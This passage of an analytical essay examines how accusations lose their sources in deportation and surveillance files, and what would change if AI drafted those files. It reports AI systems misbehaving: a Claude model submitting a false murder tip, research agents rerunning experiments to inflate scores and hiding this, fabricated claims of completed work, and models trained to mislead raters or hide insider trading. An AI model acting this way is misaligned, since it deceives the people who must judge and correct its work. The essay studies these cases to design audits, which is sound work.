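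Armstrong is a partial exception, because he did have a view of what antisemitism was. He had received no guidance and relied on what he called a "common understanding in our culture". He told the court that people who claim to be against Israel but not against Jews are using "a dodge". His test was broader than the State Department's published definition, which says that criticism of Israel similar to that made of other countries is not antisemitic.

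The whole chain may have served a decision that had already been made. Young considered the government's witnesses decent and credible professionals, but concluded that their superiors had used them "to reach foregone conclusions". According to the plaintiffs' filing, HSI headquarters told agents on 7 March, the day before Rubio declared Khalil deportable, to locate him and put him under surveillance. This offers some support for Young's conclusion, although agents might also prepare for a decision that was merely likely. If Rubio wanted these deportations whatever the evidence, nobody misled him. The cases are therefore better evidence of how attribution disappears than of how an honest authorizer is deceived. Clearer documents might still have helped, because Watson and Armstrong would have found it harder to sign without noticing that nobody had made the judgment.

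### The government's position and the appeal

The government's witnesses all denied that there was a policy of deporting people for their views. Rubio argued that a visa is a privilege, which the government may revoke if it learns something that would have led it to refuse the visa. He said he was acting against disruptive campus movements and their effect on the country, not against opinions. Armstrong stressed the danger of missing a real threat and told the court that mistakes in this work could lead to another 9/11. That danger is a good reason to investigate people carefully, but it does not explain why nobody checked Canary Mission's descriptions.

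Young agreed with the government that there was no plan to deport every pro-Palestinian non-citizen. But he found by clear and convincing evidence that Rubio and the Secretary of Homeland Security had deliberately targeted a few people to frighten others into silence, and he ruled that this violated the First Amendment.

On 22 January 2026, the court declared the deportation policy unconstitutional and set it aside, according to *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio* by the Knight Institute, which represents the plaintiffs. The order also protected people who had belonged to the plaintiff associations during the lawsuit. If the government changed such a person's immigration status for the worse and the person sued, the judge would presume retaliation for protected speech unless the government proved otherwise by clear and convincing evidence, the institute explains. The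 appeals court has suspended this protection. As of late November 2026, the two sides had finished their written arguments and were waiting for a hearing date.

Khan Suri won release on bail in May 2025. That November, an immigration court ruled separately that he could be deported, and his lawyers are appealing, according to The Hoya.

### Provenance that travels with a claim

An agency could prevent losses like those in Khan Suri's file by attaching a provenance record to every accusation that shows where it came from and what people have done to it since. Later officials could add assessments under their own names but could not reword the original entry. If they left an accusation or a contrary fact out of a summary, the software would record the omission.

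The determination on Khan Suri might then have included an entry like this:

- Claim: he spreads Hamas propaganda on social media.
- Source: the Middle East Forum and a person who claims to be affiliated with it.
- Checks: no recorded assessment of the posts themselves.
- Confidence: none stated by the analyst.
- Contrary facts: the State Department searched and found no further evidence of antisemitic conduct.

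Rubio would see from the source line that the two accusers might be a single source, much as five of the twelve items on the hypothetical repair yard came from one informant. He would also see from the line about checks that HSI had recorded no judgment of the posts for him to defer to.

Software should copy these entries, because people make mistakes even when they try to quote exactly. Young quotes Wilson's memo as describing the suspended Tufts group as "now-banned". The letter from the ACLU of Vermont, whose lawyers represent Öztürk, gives the same word as "non-banned", which reverses the meaning. The Intercept's article on the release of the documents named Khan Suri, Öztürk and three others as the plaintiffs, but the academic associations had brought the lawsuit. Each entry should therefore link to the original document so that readers can check it quickly.

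Provenance records preserve contrary facts only if someone has found them. Canary Mission cited a vigil at Columbia in November 2023 as evidence that Mahdawi had called for Israel's destruction. According to the plaintiffs, he told the crowd that Palestine would be free for Jews, Christians and Muslims, and asked a man who had shouted an antisemitic message to leave. An analyst required to list contrary facts would at least have had a reason to look for a recording. An agency could also assign the search for contrary facts to someone on the student's side, like the advocates who act for people accused in secret.

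Full entries would make files longer, and busy officials might skip them. The summary at the top of the file could show only the source and the strongest contrary fact for each accusation, and link to the rest. Agencies would also have to protect confidential informants, perhaps by replacing each name with a fixed code so that readers could still see when several claims came from the same person.

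### If a language model wrote every document

A language model could make these losses more common. The older models that Alessa and colleagues tested changed the sentiment of about one text in five when they summarised it. If a model did that independently at each of three rewrites, only about half of the texts would keep their original sentiment throughout. Current models may do much better, but an agency could also use them on far more people. HSI had to pull analysts off other work to get through 5,000 names, while a model could write all four documents for every name on the list.

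If a single model wrote all four documents from the same material, the chain would also lose its second opinion. The State Department's doubts about Khan Suri and Öztürk came from officials in another department, who had their own reputations and legal risks to consider. The model could write a memo that sounded just as independent without searching for anything new. It would probably also write more smoothly. Armstrong's ellipsis and brackets at least showed where somebody had altered HSI's sentence, but a model that paraphrased it would leave no such marks.

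On the other hand, software can keep every version, and a simple program can compare them and flag each place where "according to" or "may" disappears between one document and the next. This would have caught both changes to the accusations against Khan Suri. An auditor could also rerun the model with one fact added or removed, which nobody can do with Armstrong's decision. If the recommendation on Öztürk stayed the same with and without Wilson's doubts in the file, the auditor would know that the doubts had not affected it.

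This only works if a separate program stores the versions, as with the log of a proposer's searches. Someone also has to open a sample of the sources, because a model can attach a real link to a claim that the linked page does not support.

The auditor also needs access to the records. There were fewer than 50 referrals by June 2025, so one inspector spending an hour on each could have compared all the documents in little more than a working week. It took a lawsuit, a nine-day trial and about ten months for the public to be able to compare even five people's files, because government lawyers claimed several kinds of legal privilege over the documents. They could make the same claims over a model's logs unless the law gave an inspector the right to see the logs.

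## AI systems whose own reports misled their readers

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model, sent a message to a Philadelphia police website in which it falsely claimed to recall seeing a person near the scene of an unsolved murder. In the deportation cases, officials repeated other people's accusations and left out who had made them, whereas this statement came from no witness.

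AI systems have also overstated real results and summarised sources carelessly, misleading the people who judge their work. These errors can be harder to spot than fabrications because much of the surrounding text is true.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic had the model "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to its October report, as quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. One of those pages described an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it had seen "someone matching the description" around the street named on the page. It asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields blank. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page did not describe a suspect.

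Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. Based on the transcript, the company thinks Claude was producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone. The stock wording and blank fields fit that reading, although Anthropic has an interest in it and says its view may change. UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip* reports that the model was told to stop before submitting, but it seems to confuse the incident with a separate test, in which the same model submitted forms because it expected one more confirmation page.

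The form generated an email that went to a spam folder, so nobody read it. The police have not explained why it went there. Normally a person reviews each tip before investigators get it. That reviewer would have seen a vague statement from a witness who asked for a call but left no number, and a careful reviewer might also have noticed the missing description. But these flaws were specific to this tip, and a model could just as easily have made up a number and a description.

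Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They could hardly have found the submission sooner themselves, since their copy was in the spam folder and they had no reason to look there. Anthropic had the transcript, but one completed form among many automated tasks is easy to miss unless someone is searching for it. The company added automatic detection of this kind of behaviour only afterwards, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026). When Anthropic tested its new controls on the incidents it had found, they blocked all of them.

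If the tip had got past the spam filter and the reviewer, it would have entered the underlying record as an anonymous sighting. A proposer that later searched the record could have cited the tip accurately. An independent evidence pipeline might not have helped, because it could have drawn on the same tip line. Two AI agents that visited the same page could have looked like two witnesses who agreed. Police should give little weight to agreement between tips when a reader of the web page could have written everything in them.

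### Research agents that oversold their results

Overstatement is easier to study in scientific work, where experts can compare an AI's report with its experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a better way of training language models. Their results were compared with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

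On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method slowed training, and part of its improvement came from outside the task's scope. After the researchers adjusted for both, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5 claimed an improvement in its write-up, but its method did not improve performance.

Both models had inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance, so a model that repeats a run often enough will eventually get a good score. If a useless method's scores vary around the baseline with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the baseline. The models' working transcripts showed that both recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model being trained). In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing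 and only for some of the measurements. Sol did not mention them in its write-up.

The write-ups also described at length new methods that did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work those methods were based on. Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups were not directly untrue on this point but left out that the methods were unhelpful, borrowed or both. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had probably memorised. The model did not mention the human method in its account, although it had searched the code for the method's name.

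In the same way, a proposer could run many tests on a person's phone records and report only the matches. Suppose it tests 20 possible links between a candidate and an armed group, and each test has a 5% chance of producing a match by coincidence. An innocent candidate then has a 64% chance of at least one match. If the file contains only the match, the authorizer will think the chance of a coincidence was 1 in 20. A log of all 20 tests would correct this mistake. Owen and Bye could tell that the write-ups were misleading because they had a similar record, the transcripts.

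This was a single task with a few models, but a larger study, *Into the Unknown* (Kim and colleagues, 2026), found worse misreporting. Nine agents each worked on the open problems behind 15 scientific papers and wrote up their results, for a total of 135 submissions. In 90 of them, the agent's paper did not match its code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and 68 contained false claims of completed work. Like the Philadelphia tip, these false claims described things that had not happened.

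Agents that did better research did not reliably report it better. Three agents built on freely downloadable models met the fewest scientific requirements, but their rates of passing the integrity checks overlapped with those of three Claude models. An agency therefore cannot assume that a system that is good at finding threats is also good at describing them. Kim and colleagues also asked for records such as a timestamped plan written before the evaluation and a log of each training run, but 128 of the 135 submissions fell short on required files or records. That is a practical reason to have separate software keep the log, even if nobody suspects the agent of hiding anything.

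These counts may be inexact. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a review of this literature, notes that the verdicts come almost entirely from experts or from a single AI judge. Any validation of the verdicts covered whole submissions, and the review identifies no study that checked them claim by claim against the judgments of people who could not see the original verdict. An AI judge could inflate the totals by counting rounding differences as contradictions, or deflate them by accepting false claims because they are fluently written. Still, an earlier benchmark that the review cites found fabricated or invalidated results in about 80% of inspected cases, so the problem does not depend on one judge.

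An agent can also be selective about outside reviews of its work. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes an experiment in which agents spent up to six days on the central question of an unpublished paper, whose human authors then graded the results. The agents could show their drafts to several AI reviewing tools. They gave too much weight to the most lenient one, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports, although their self-reviews had never recommended acceptance. The human graders rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 1 and 2 out of 6.

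A proposer with a choice of second reviewers could do the same, so a reviewer's findings should go straight to the authorizer. One grader in the experiment also found the agents' prose "dense and heavily hedged", so much so that it obscured what they had done. An authorizer might take a page of qualifications as a sign of honesty and still not learn which of them matters.

### Summaries that are broader than their sources

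A summary can mislead even if the system that wrote it had no results of its own to defend. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts from leading scientific journals. It checked whether the summaries dropped the limits on who or what a finding applied to, put a past result into the present tense, or turned a description into a recommendation. For example, "the treatment was effective in this study" might become "the treatment is effective".

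Most of the models broadened the findings, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Three of them, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Asking for accuracy seems to have increased overgeneralisation, because models told to avoid inaccuracies were nearly twice as likely to overgeneralise as models simply asked for a summary. Peters and Chin-Yee also found that the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. For example, if people overgeneralised in 20% of their summaries, the models would do so in about 55% of theirs.

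All three changes could easily happen in an evidence file. Suppose a patrol reports that armed men stopped at the repair yard twice in May. A summary that drops the dates and changes the tense reads "armed men use the yard", and adding a recommendation turns this into "the yard should be treated as a militant site". No word in the first summary is false, and many readers would accept it as a fair shortening. But one would also expect two visits in May if the yard were a garage with a few militants among its customers.

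The models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested are now old. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes a project in which Owen Queen and James Zou used 20 models to revisit 50 widely cited findings about language models. Most of the findings had disappeared or become much weaker within 15 months of publication. Peters and Chin-Yee's study of summaries is more than 15 months old, so its percentages are probably a poor guide to current systems. But in that study, newer models tended to do worse than older ones, which is a reason not to assume that the problem has gone away. An agency would have to test the system it uses on its own kind of documents.

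The finding also makes it harder to identify why a proposer errs. If its errors all make the evidence look stronger, it may have learned to seek approval, but a summariser can produce the same pattern without having learned this, just by broadening every claim. An auditor can distinguish the two by checking evidence in the candidate's favour. A summariser that broadens everything should turn "the patrol saw no weapons on two visits" into "there are no weapons at the yard" about as often as it broadens the incriminating reports, while a system that seeks approval should broaden mainly the incriminating ones.

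### How training can reward looking right

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models may learn to overgeneralise partly because people prefer answers that sound helpful and widely applicable. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely. This makes the model better at the task if the raters see everything that matters and judge it correctly, but if they see only part of what happened, training also rewards work that looks good because its faults are out of view.

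*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI agent installs software for a user who sees only the log of its commands. The agent can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. When the installation fails, the user sees a log with no errors and gives a good rating.

The argument needs only some simple bookkeeping. For any way of behaving, the average value that a rater sees equals its true average value, plus the amount by which the rater overestimates it, minus the amount by which she underestimates it:

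seen value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Training on a rater's scores selects the behaviour that she rates highest. Suppose a thorough proposer has a true value of 70 points. The rater never sees its searches that came up empty, so she underestimates its work by 10 points and gives it 60. Another proposer skips some checks and hides the ones that fail. Its true value is 55, but the rater's errors add 12 points and subtract only 2, so she gives it 65. Training therefore selects the second proposer, although its true value is 15 points lower.

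If training picks a behaviour that is truly worse than the best one available, that formula implies that the rater overestimates the chosen behaviour more, underestimates it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. In overjustification, the system gives up real performance to look good. Their example is an agent that fills the log with detail the user did not want, to prove that all went well. A proposer might attach 30 pages of routine search records for the same reason, and the authorizer would lose the time she needed for the two pages that mattered.

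This can happen without any intention to deceive, but it assumes that developers treat the ratings as if the raters had seen everything. Lang and colleagues show that developers who correctly model what the raters could see can sometimes recover what the raters actually wanted. In other cases, several quite different goals would produce identical ratings, so developers cannot tell from the ratings which goal is correct and need to show the raters more.

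*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect in practice. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs, and gave human evaluators three to ten minutes to judge each answer. After training, the models were more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the passage questions and 18.3 for the programs. When answering questions, the models had learned to pick out or make up supporting evidence and to argue consistently for false conclusions. When programming, they produced faulty code that passed the simple tests evaluators were likely to try.

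Nobody had asked these models to mislead, and a detection method that worked on models deliberately built to deceive did not work on them. The models were weak by today's standards and the numbers will be out of date, but Lang and colleagues' argument does not depend on how capable a model is. The evaluators also had more time than the 20 seconds that one Israeli officer reported spending on each name from Lavender.

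Later work tried changing when people give their ratings. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues trained assistants that advised people on shopping, restaurants and courses. Ordinary training on immediate reactions encouraged answers that pleased users but served them badly. The researchers also trained assistants on ratings that people gave only after seeing a plausible simulation of what would happen if they took the advice. These assistants gave users better results.

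The equivalent for designations would be to reward a proposer only after someone independently establishes whether the yard was a garage. That might take months, and a strike can destroy the evidence. An agency could more easily stop counting approvals as successes and have trained raters compare a sample of files with the full record. The raters would see the gearbox call and give a low score to a file that left it out.

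It is less clear how much of the behaviour seen in 2026 comes from this kind of training. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), Anthropic calls most of the incidents in its October report "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. The company is changing its training in response. Owen and Bye think the repeated runs were probably reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Both explanations suggest that training rewarded finished tasks and high scores, but they do not establish that human raters taught the models to write misleading reports by approving them.

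### Did any of these systems mean to deceive?

No deployed system in these examples strategically built a false case for a threat designation. The Philadelphia tip was not part of an attempt to designate anyone, and the research agents were being tested. The summarising models had no known stake in what they summarised.

Some of the evidence comes close to showing intent. Fable 5 and Sol both recognised that their reruns would inflate their scores, and went ahead. Owen and Bye nevertheless leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. A model's own words cannot settle the question. Anthropic cautions that they are not a reliable guide to the model's motives, and *Beyond fabrication* cites experiments in which models' stated reasoning did not reflect how they had reached their answers. An admission like Fable 5's is still useful, because auditors can use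 it to identify which runs to check.

In a 2023 laboratory experiment, which *Beyond fabrication* also cites, Scheurer and colleagues put a language model under pressure as a simulated stock trader. It traded on an insider tip and then hid the reason from its manager. Other experimenters have told an AI to steer a user towards a wrong choice. These results show that models can mislead people in situations researchers designed for the purpose, but not how often a system would do so in ordinary use, or whether one that prepares evidence files ever has.

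The lack of a known case among systems such as Lavender and Maven is weak reassurance, because outsiders have hardly been able to examine them. Research agents are the best-documented examples largely because people looking for mistakes could read their transcripts and code.

An agency could check each claim in a sample of files against its own underlying records, using auditors who do not know whether the authorizer approved the designation. Like the random audits of target lists, this would probably expose a careless system, which makes errors in many files. But if a system distorts only the three files in 1,000 that matter to its aim, a random sample of 100 files will miss all three about 73% of the time. Auditors should therefore also check every file that a strike or deportation depended on, since a distortion there would do the most harm.

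## Secret court hearings and the lawyers who argue for the absent person

Between October 2016 and June 2017, four American judges approved secret surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. Each judge read an application from the FBI and the Justice Department, and nobody argued against it. In December 2019, the department's Inspector General found "at least 17 significant errors or omissions" in the four applications, the ABA Journal reported.

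The judges sat on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978 to rule on requests to monitor suspected foreign agents. It normally hears only the government, because a target who knew about the request could change phones. A judge there depends on a file that the government wrote, much as an authorizer depends on a file that an AI wrote. Governments have had decades to try remedies for this dependence.

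### What the judges were told about Carter Page

The FBI had to show probable cause to believe that Page was an agent of Russia. In its first application, it said he had met two powerful Russians in Moscow in July 2016 and acted as a go-between in a conspiracy between the Trump campaign and the Russian government. These claims came from Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whom a research firm had hired to look into Trump's ties to Russia. The FBI also described Page's earlier contacts with Russian intelligence officers in the application.

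The Inspector General found seven of the 17 problems in this first application. Two were statements that the FBI's own records did not support, such as a claim that investigators had corroborated Steele's past reporting and used it in criminal proceedings. In the other five, the FBI left something out:

- Page had been an approved contact of the CIA from 2008 to 2013, and had told the agency about his dealings with one of the Russian officers mentioned in the application.
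- He had told an FBI informant that he had never met Paul Manafort, the campaign chairman for whom he was supposedly acting as a go-between.
- The application used some of his remarks to the informant but not his denials of the Moscow meetings.
- Another campaign adviser had denied to an informant that the campaign was working with Russia.
- Steele himself had described one of his key sources as a boaster who might embellish.

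The first omission probably matters most. The judge was told that the man had met Russian spies but not that he had reported a meeting to the CIA, which would have made him look much less suspicious.

The later applications were worse because the FBI knew more by then. In January 2017 its agents interviewed Steele's main source, whose account contradicted parts of Steele's reports. In two of the renewals, the FBI told the court that the agents had found this source "truthful and cooperative" but did not mention the contradictions. A judge would naturally take the phrase as support for Steele's reports, but if the source was truthful, the contradictions were a reason to doubt them.

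According to The Washington Times (2019), an FBI lawyer also altered an email from the CIA to read that Page had not been a source, in order to get the surveillance renewed in 2017.

The Inspector General found no evidence that political bias led the FBI to open the wider investigation, or that the agents who prepared the applications had misled the court on purpose, though he considered their explanations unsatisfactory. He was struck that "three separate, hand-picked teams" had made such basic errors in a case they expected others to examine closely one day (quoted in Fortune, 2019). In January 2020 the court disclosed that the Justice Department no longer believed there had been probable cause for at least the last two applications.

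### The duty to disclose contrary facts

The American Bar Association's model rules of conduct require a lawyer who appears before a judge without an opponent to disclose every material fact the lawyer knows, including facts that hurt the lawyer's own side. FBI policy also requires every factual statement in an application to be "scrupulously accurate".

The lawyers' rule covers only what the lawyer knows. The Inspector General's report, quoted by National Review, says that the FBI team failed to tell Justice Department officials about significant information that undercut the applications. The department's lawyers therefore could not disclose it. The 2024 law that last renewed and amended the surveillance rules tried to close this gap. Whoever swears to an application must now certify that, to the best of their knowledge, the department has been told about everything that might reasonably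 cast doubt on the application.

Even an honest applicant has to recognise a fact as contrary before disclosing it. To an agent who is already convinced that Page is working for Russia, his denial is what a Russian agent would say, and leaving it out seems harmless. The hypothetical proposer at the repair yard could make the same mistake with the call about the ambulance's gearbox. If it has already classed the call as irrelevant, an instruction to report contrary evidence will not make it report the call. Developers should still give the instruction, since doing so takes almost no effort and would make it easier to show afterwards that an omission broke a rule. But somebody who does not share the proposer's theory also has to look at the material.

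Leaving evidence out is also less likely to be punished than falsifying it. The lawyer who altered the email pleaded guilty to a crime, but no one at the FBI was convicted for leaving out Page's denials.

### What 29 more applications showed

The Page applications had passed the FBI's existing check, known as the Woods Procedures. An agent collects a document to support each factual statement in an application, and a supervisor compares the statements with the documents. New York University's Reiss Center on Law and Security (2020) describes the procedures as a safeguard for hearings that lack an opposing side.

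After the Page report, the Inspector General examined how well the check had worked in 29 other applications to monitor people in the United States. Horowitz (2020) gave the first results in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*. Four applications had no supporting file, and in three of those cases FBI officials did not know whether one had ever existed, according to the ABA Journal's *FBI secret wiretap applications had errors and made assertions lacking factual backup*. The other 25 all had apparent errors or poorly supported facts, an average of about 20 per application.

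The audit mostly found careless paperwork, while the Page report had found facts that could have changed a judge's mind. When the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General finished the audit in September 2021, the government had told the court about 209 errors in the 29 applications and considered only four of them material. Many of the rest were mistakes like a wrong date. The department decided which of its own errors were material, so the true number of material errors may be higher.

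In the Page review, investigators read the FBI's emails and case files and interviewed more than a hundred people, so they could see what the applications left out. For the 29 applications in the audit, auditors looked for a document supporting each sentence. That method can catch false statements but not omitted facts, so the audit doesn't show how many of the 29 applications left out something as important as Page's work with the CIA.

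A check against a supporting file can fail even on the sentences it covers. "Truthful and cooperative" would pass because the agents had formed that opinion. The CIA email would also pass if the checker compared the application with the altered copy. A proposer that shows only the incriminating items, as in the 20-item example, can attach a genuine document for each one and get a perfect score.

Advance notice weakened the check further. emptywheel (2020), a blog that follows surveillance cases, noted that FBI offices knew beforehand which files reviewers would inspect, so they could tidy them up. It proposed collecting a sample of files without warning before visiting the office. The Justice Department told the court in 2020 that it would also begin completeness reviews, in which its lawyers search the case file for facts that an application should have included. These reviews are the right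 test for omissions, but they take far longer, and the department is still checking its own applications after a judge has approved them.

### Outside advisers in the surveillance court

The surveillance court often changes or refuses the applications it reads. For 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) lists 257 proposed applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches. The court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three completely, so it changed or refused 39%. Figures based only on final applications show far fewer changes, because the government revises or withdraws weak drafts first. On that basis, the court approved all 250 requests for electronic surveillance and modified eight. A judge can question a weak claim in a draft but has no way to ask about a CIA relationship that the draft does not mention.

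In 2015 Congress provided for the court to appoint amici curiae, or friends of the court, who are mostly lawyers with security clearances and can argue against the government's position. The court must appoint one when an application raises a novel or significant question of law, unless it finds this inappropriate, and it may appoint one in any other case. The Page applications depended on facts about one man and raised no obviously new legal question, and none of the four judges appointed an amicus. In January 2020, after the surveillance had ended, the court asked David Kris, a former Justice Department official, to assess the FBI's planned reforms, and he told it they were insufficient.

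The court rarely appoints an amicus. In 2024 it received 352 applications and made seven appointments, shared among five people, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. At least two of the seven were to review whole surveillance programmes, so more than 98% of applications to monitor particular people went ahead without an amicus.

Those programmes operated under section 702 of the surveillance law, which let agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a court order for each person. Since April 2024 the court has had to appoint an amicus for every review of the programme's rules, with narrow exceptions. It did so each time through 2025, according to PCLOB, the federal board that oversees privacy in counterterrorism. Amici had some influence on these reviews. In 2025 they warned that a new category of collection would expose more information about Americans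 when officials vetted foreign travellers. The court addressed the warning in its ruling, and the government tightened its limits on sharing that information.

This is good evidence that an outside lawyer can improve a rule, but much weaker evidence that one can improve individual designations, where an advocate has to find facts. A capable lawyer can spot problems in a proposed procedure by reading it, but could not have learned from the Page application that the CIA had vouched for some of Page's contacts.

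Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, told Congress in January that the court still heard only the government in too many cases. Goitein also said the 2024 law had made things worse by restricting the issues amici may address and favouring former government staff for the role. Former staff have some advantages, since they know where agencies keep things and which questions an agent would rather avoid. The restriction on issues is harder to defend, because an amicus who notices a problem outside the assigned question may be unable to raise it.

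Under the 2024 law, once the court appoints an amicus for a section 702 review, it generally has 60 days to rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). Only the government can appeal, and it has no reason to when it wins, so higher judges see refusals but rarely approvals, unless the court itself refers a question to them. Congress could try to give amici a right of appeal, but they are advisers, and the Constitution generally reserves appeals for people harmed by a decision.

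Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection may continue until existing court orders expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The latest order runs until March 2027. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that two senior Democrats were pushing to restore the power before the new Congress sits in January. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that, as of 18 November, it was unsettled whether this would happen through the annual defence bill.

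The general rule on amici is in another part of the law and remains in force, as does the procedure used for Page. If Congress does nothing, the government will generally have to file a separate application for each target once the current order expires. Judges would then examine more people individually, but amici seldom appear in those hearings. In May 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 to bring amici into more cases of this kind, including those that involve political campaigns, but the bill never became law. A Senate bill introduced in 2026 again has sections on the accuracy of applications, the appointment of amici, and their access to information.

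### Special advocates in British closed hearings

In a British closed hearing, the government can rely on evidence that the person on the other side is not shown. A special advocate, a lawyer with a security clearance, sees the evidence and represents that person's interests. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice Review* (2021) describes the role as a way to reduce the unfairness that secrecy creates. Parliament introduced special advocates for deportation cases in 1997 and extended closed hearings to ordinary civil claims in 2013.

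Special advocates have more power than American amici. They take part whenever the court closes a hearing to one side, whether or not the case raises a new legal question. They can cross-examine intelligence officers about the facts and argue that the government should disclose more to the person concerned.

Limits on talking with the absent person severely handicap special advocates. An advocate can talk freely with the person until the government hands over the secret material. After that, the advocate needs the court's permission to discuss the case, and the government hears about the request and may object. The person can still write to the advocate, who may only acknowledge the letter. If the secret evidence is that a man met a bomb-maker in Leeds on 4 May, the advocate cannot ask him where he was that day, so nobody in the closed courtroom would know if he had been in hospital.

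In a 2011 case about closed hearings, Lord Kerr of the UK Supreme Court wrote that evidence shielded from challenge "may positively mislead". Two years earlier, in the case of a man known as AF, the House of Lords had ruled that people under control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects, must be told enough about the allegations to instruct their advocates. The special advocate Angus McCullough later told Parliament, in remarks reproduced in Worthington's *Control Orders*, that the government had abandoned two of the three orders in that ruling and was still trying to keep the third.

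In both cases, the government had called the restriction necessary but dropped it when required to explain why. This doesn't prove that the men were harmless, since ministers may have given up the orders to protect their secrets. British judges have not extended the disclosure requirement to every kind of closed hearing, so some people still know very little about the case against them.

McCullough also said that, in preparing its cases, the government tended to rely on all of its secret material and wait for the court, with the special advocates' help, to decide what it had to disclose. This is efficient for the government but leaves a small group of lawyers to sort the material.

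In 2006 a special advocate noticed that the government had given inconsistent accounts of the same forged passport in two terrorism cases. He noticed only because he happened to be acting in both. If each case had had a different advocate, both courts would probably have accepted the account they were given.

Special advocates have been among the strongest critics of the system. When ministers proposed to extend closed hearings in 2012, fifty of them signed a response saying the government had not made the case, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government has still not made case for “inherently unfair” secret trials* (2012). In 2021 they made a joint submission to an official review of the system by Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge. They also complained that officials had objected to their speaking in public about the hearings, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021).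 That objection mattered because they are the only people outside government, apart from the judges, who have seen the process from the inside.

The UK government published Ouseley's review, *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure*, in November 2022. Ministers had not responded by April 2024. Twenty-five special advocates, most of those in practice, then told the Attorney General that they could not in good conscience accept new cases until the government fixed the system's defects. *Secret Justice* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2024) says they blamed the government for failing to provide the support they needed. The Law Gazette lists staffing and training among the disputed points.

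Within weeks, UK ministers argued in *The Government response to the independent report* that closed hearings properly balance open justice against national security. They have a fair point, because without closed hearings the government would sometimes have to drop a sound case or pay to settle a bad claim against it. But they rejected some of Ouseley's important recommendations, and McCullough (2024), in *Washed-up*, called the result a profound disappointment.

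The refusal is the most telling part of the record. The lawyers had worked inside the system for years, and 16 of them were King's Counsel, a rank reserved for senior barristers. Their main complaint in 2024 was about resources, a problem a government can fix without revealing any secrets.

### The UN Ombudsperson

The United Nations Security Council keeps a list of people and groups that it associates with Al-Qaida or ISIL (Islamic State). Every UN member state must freeze their assets and stop them from travelling. A committee of the council's 15 members decides who goes on the list, often based on intelligence that the proposing state shares with few others. For years, people on the list had no independent official to appeal to.

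In 2009 the council created an Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal. The office does not argue for either side. It spends about four months collecting information from governments, UN experts and public sources, then about two months in dialogue with the person, usually including an interview. It can extend either stage. The Ombudsperson tells the person as much of the case as governments allow, includes the person's answers in a report to the committee, and recommends removal if there is no longer a "reasonable and credible basis" for the listing.

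At first the report carried no recommendation, and the committee could remove a name only if all 15 members agreed. Under Resolution 1989, which the Security Council passed in 2011, a recommendation to remove a name now takes effect after 60 days unless all 15 members agree to keep the name or one of them refers the case to the full council.

Suppose, for illustration, that each member independently has a 5% chance of wanting to keep a particular name. Under the old rule, at least one of the 15 would block the removal 54% of the time. Under the new rule, even if each member had an 80% chance of wanting to keep the name, all 15 would agree to keep it only 3.5% of the time. Real governments lobby each other, so their votes are not independent, but the advantage clearly moved from the state that wanted to keep a name to the official who had examined the case.

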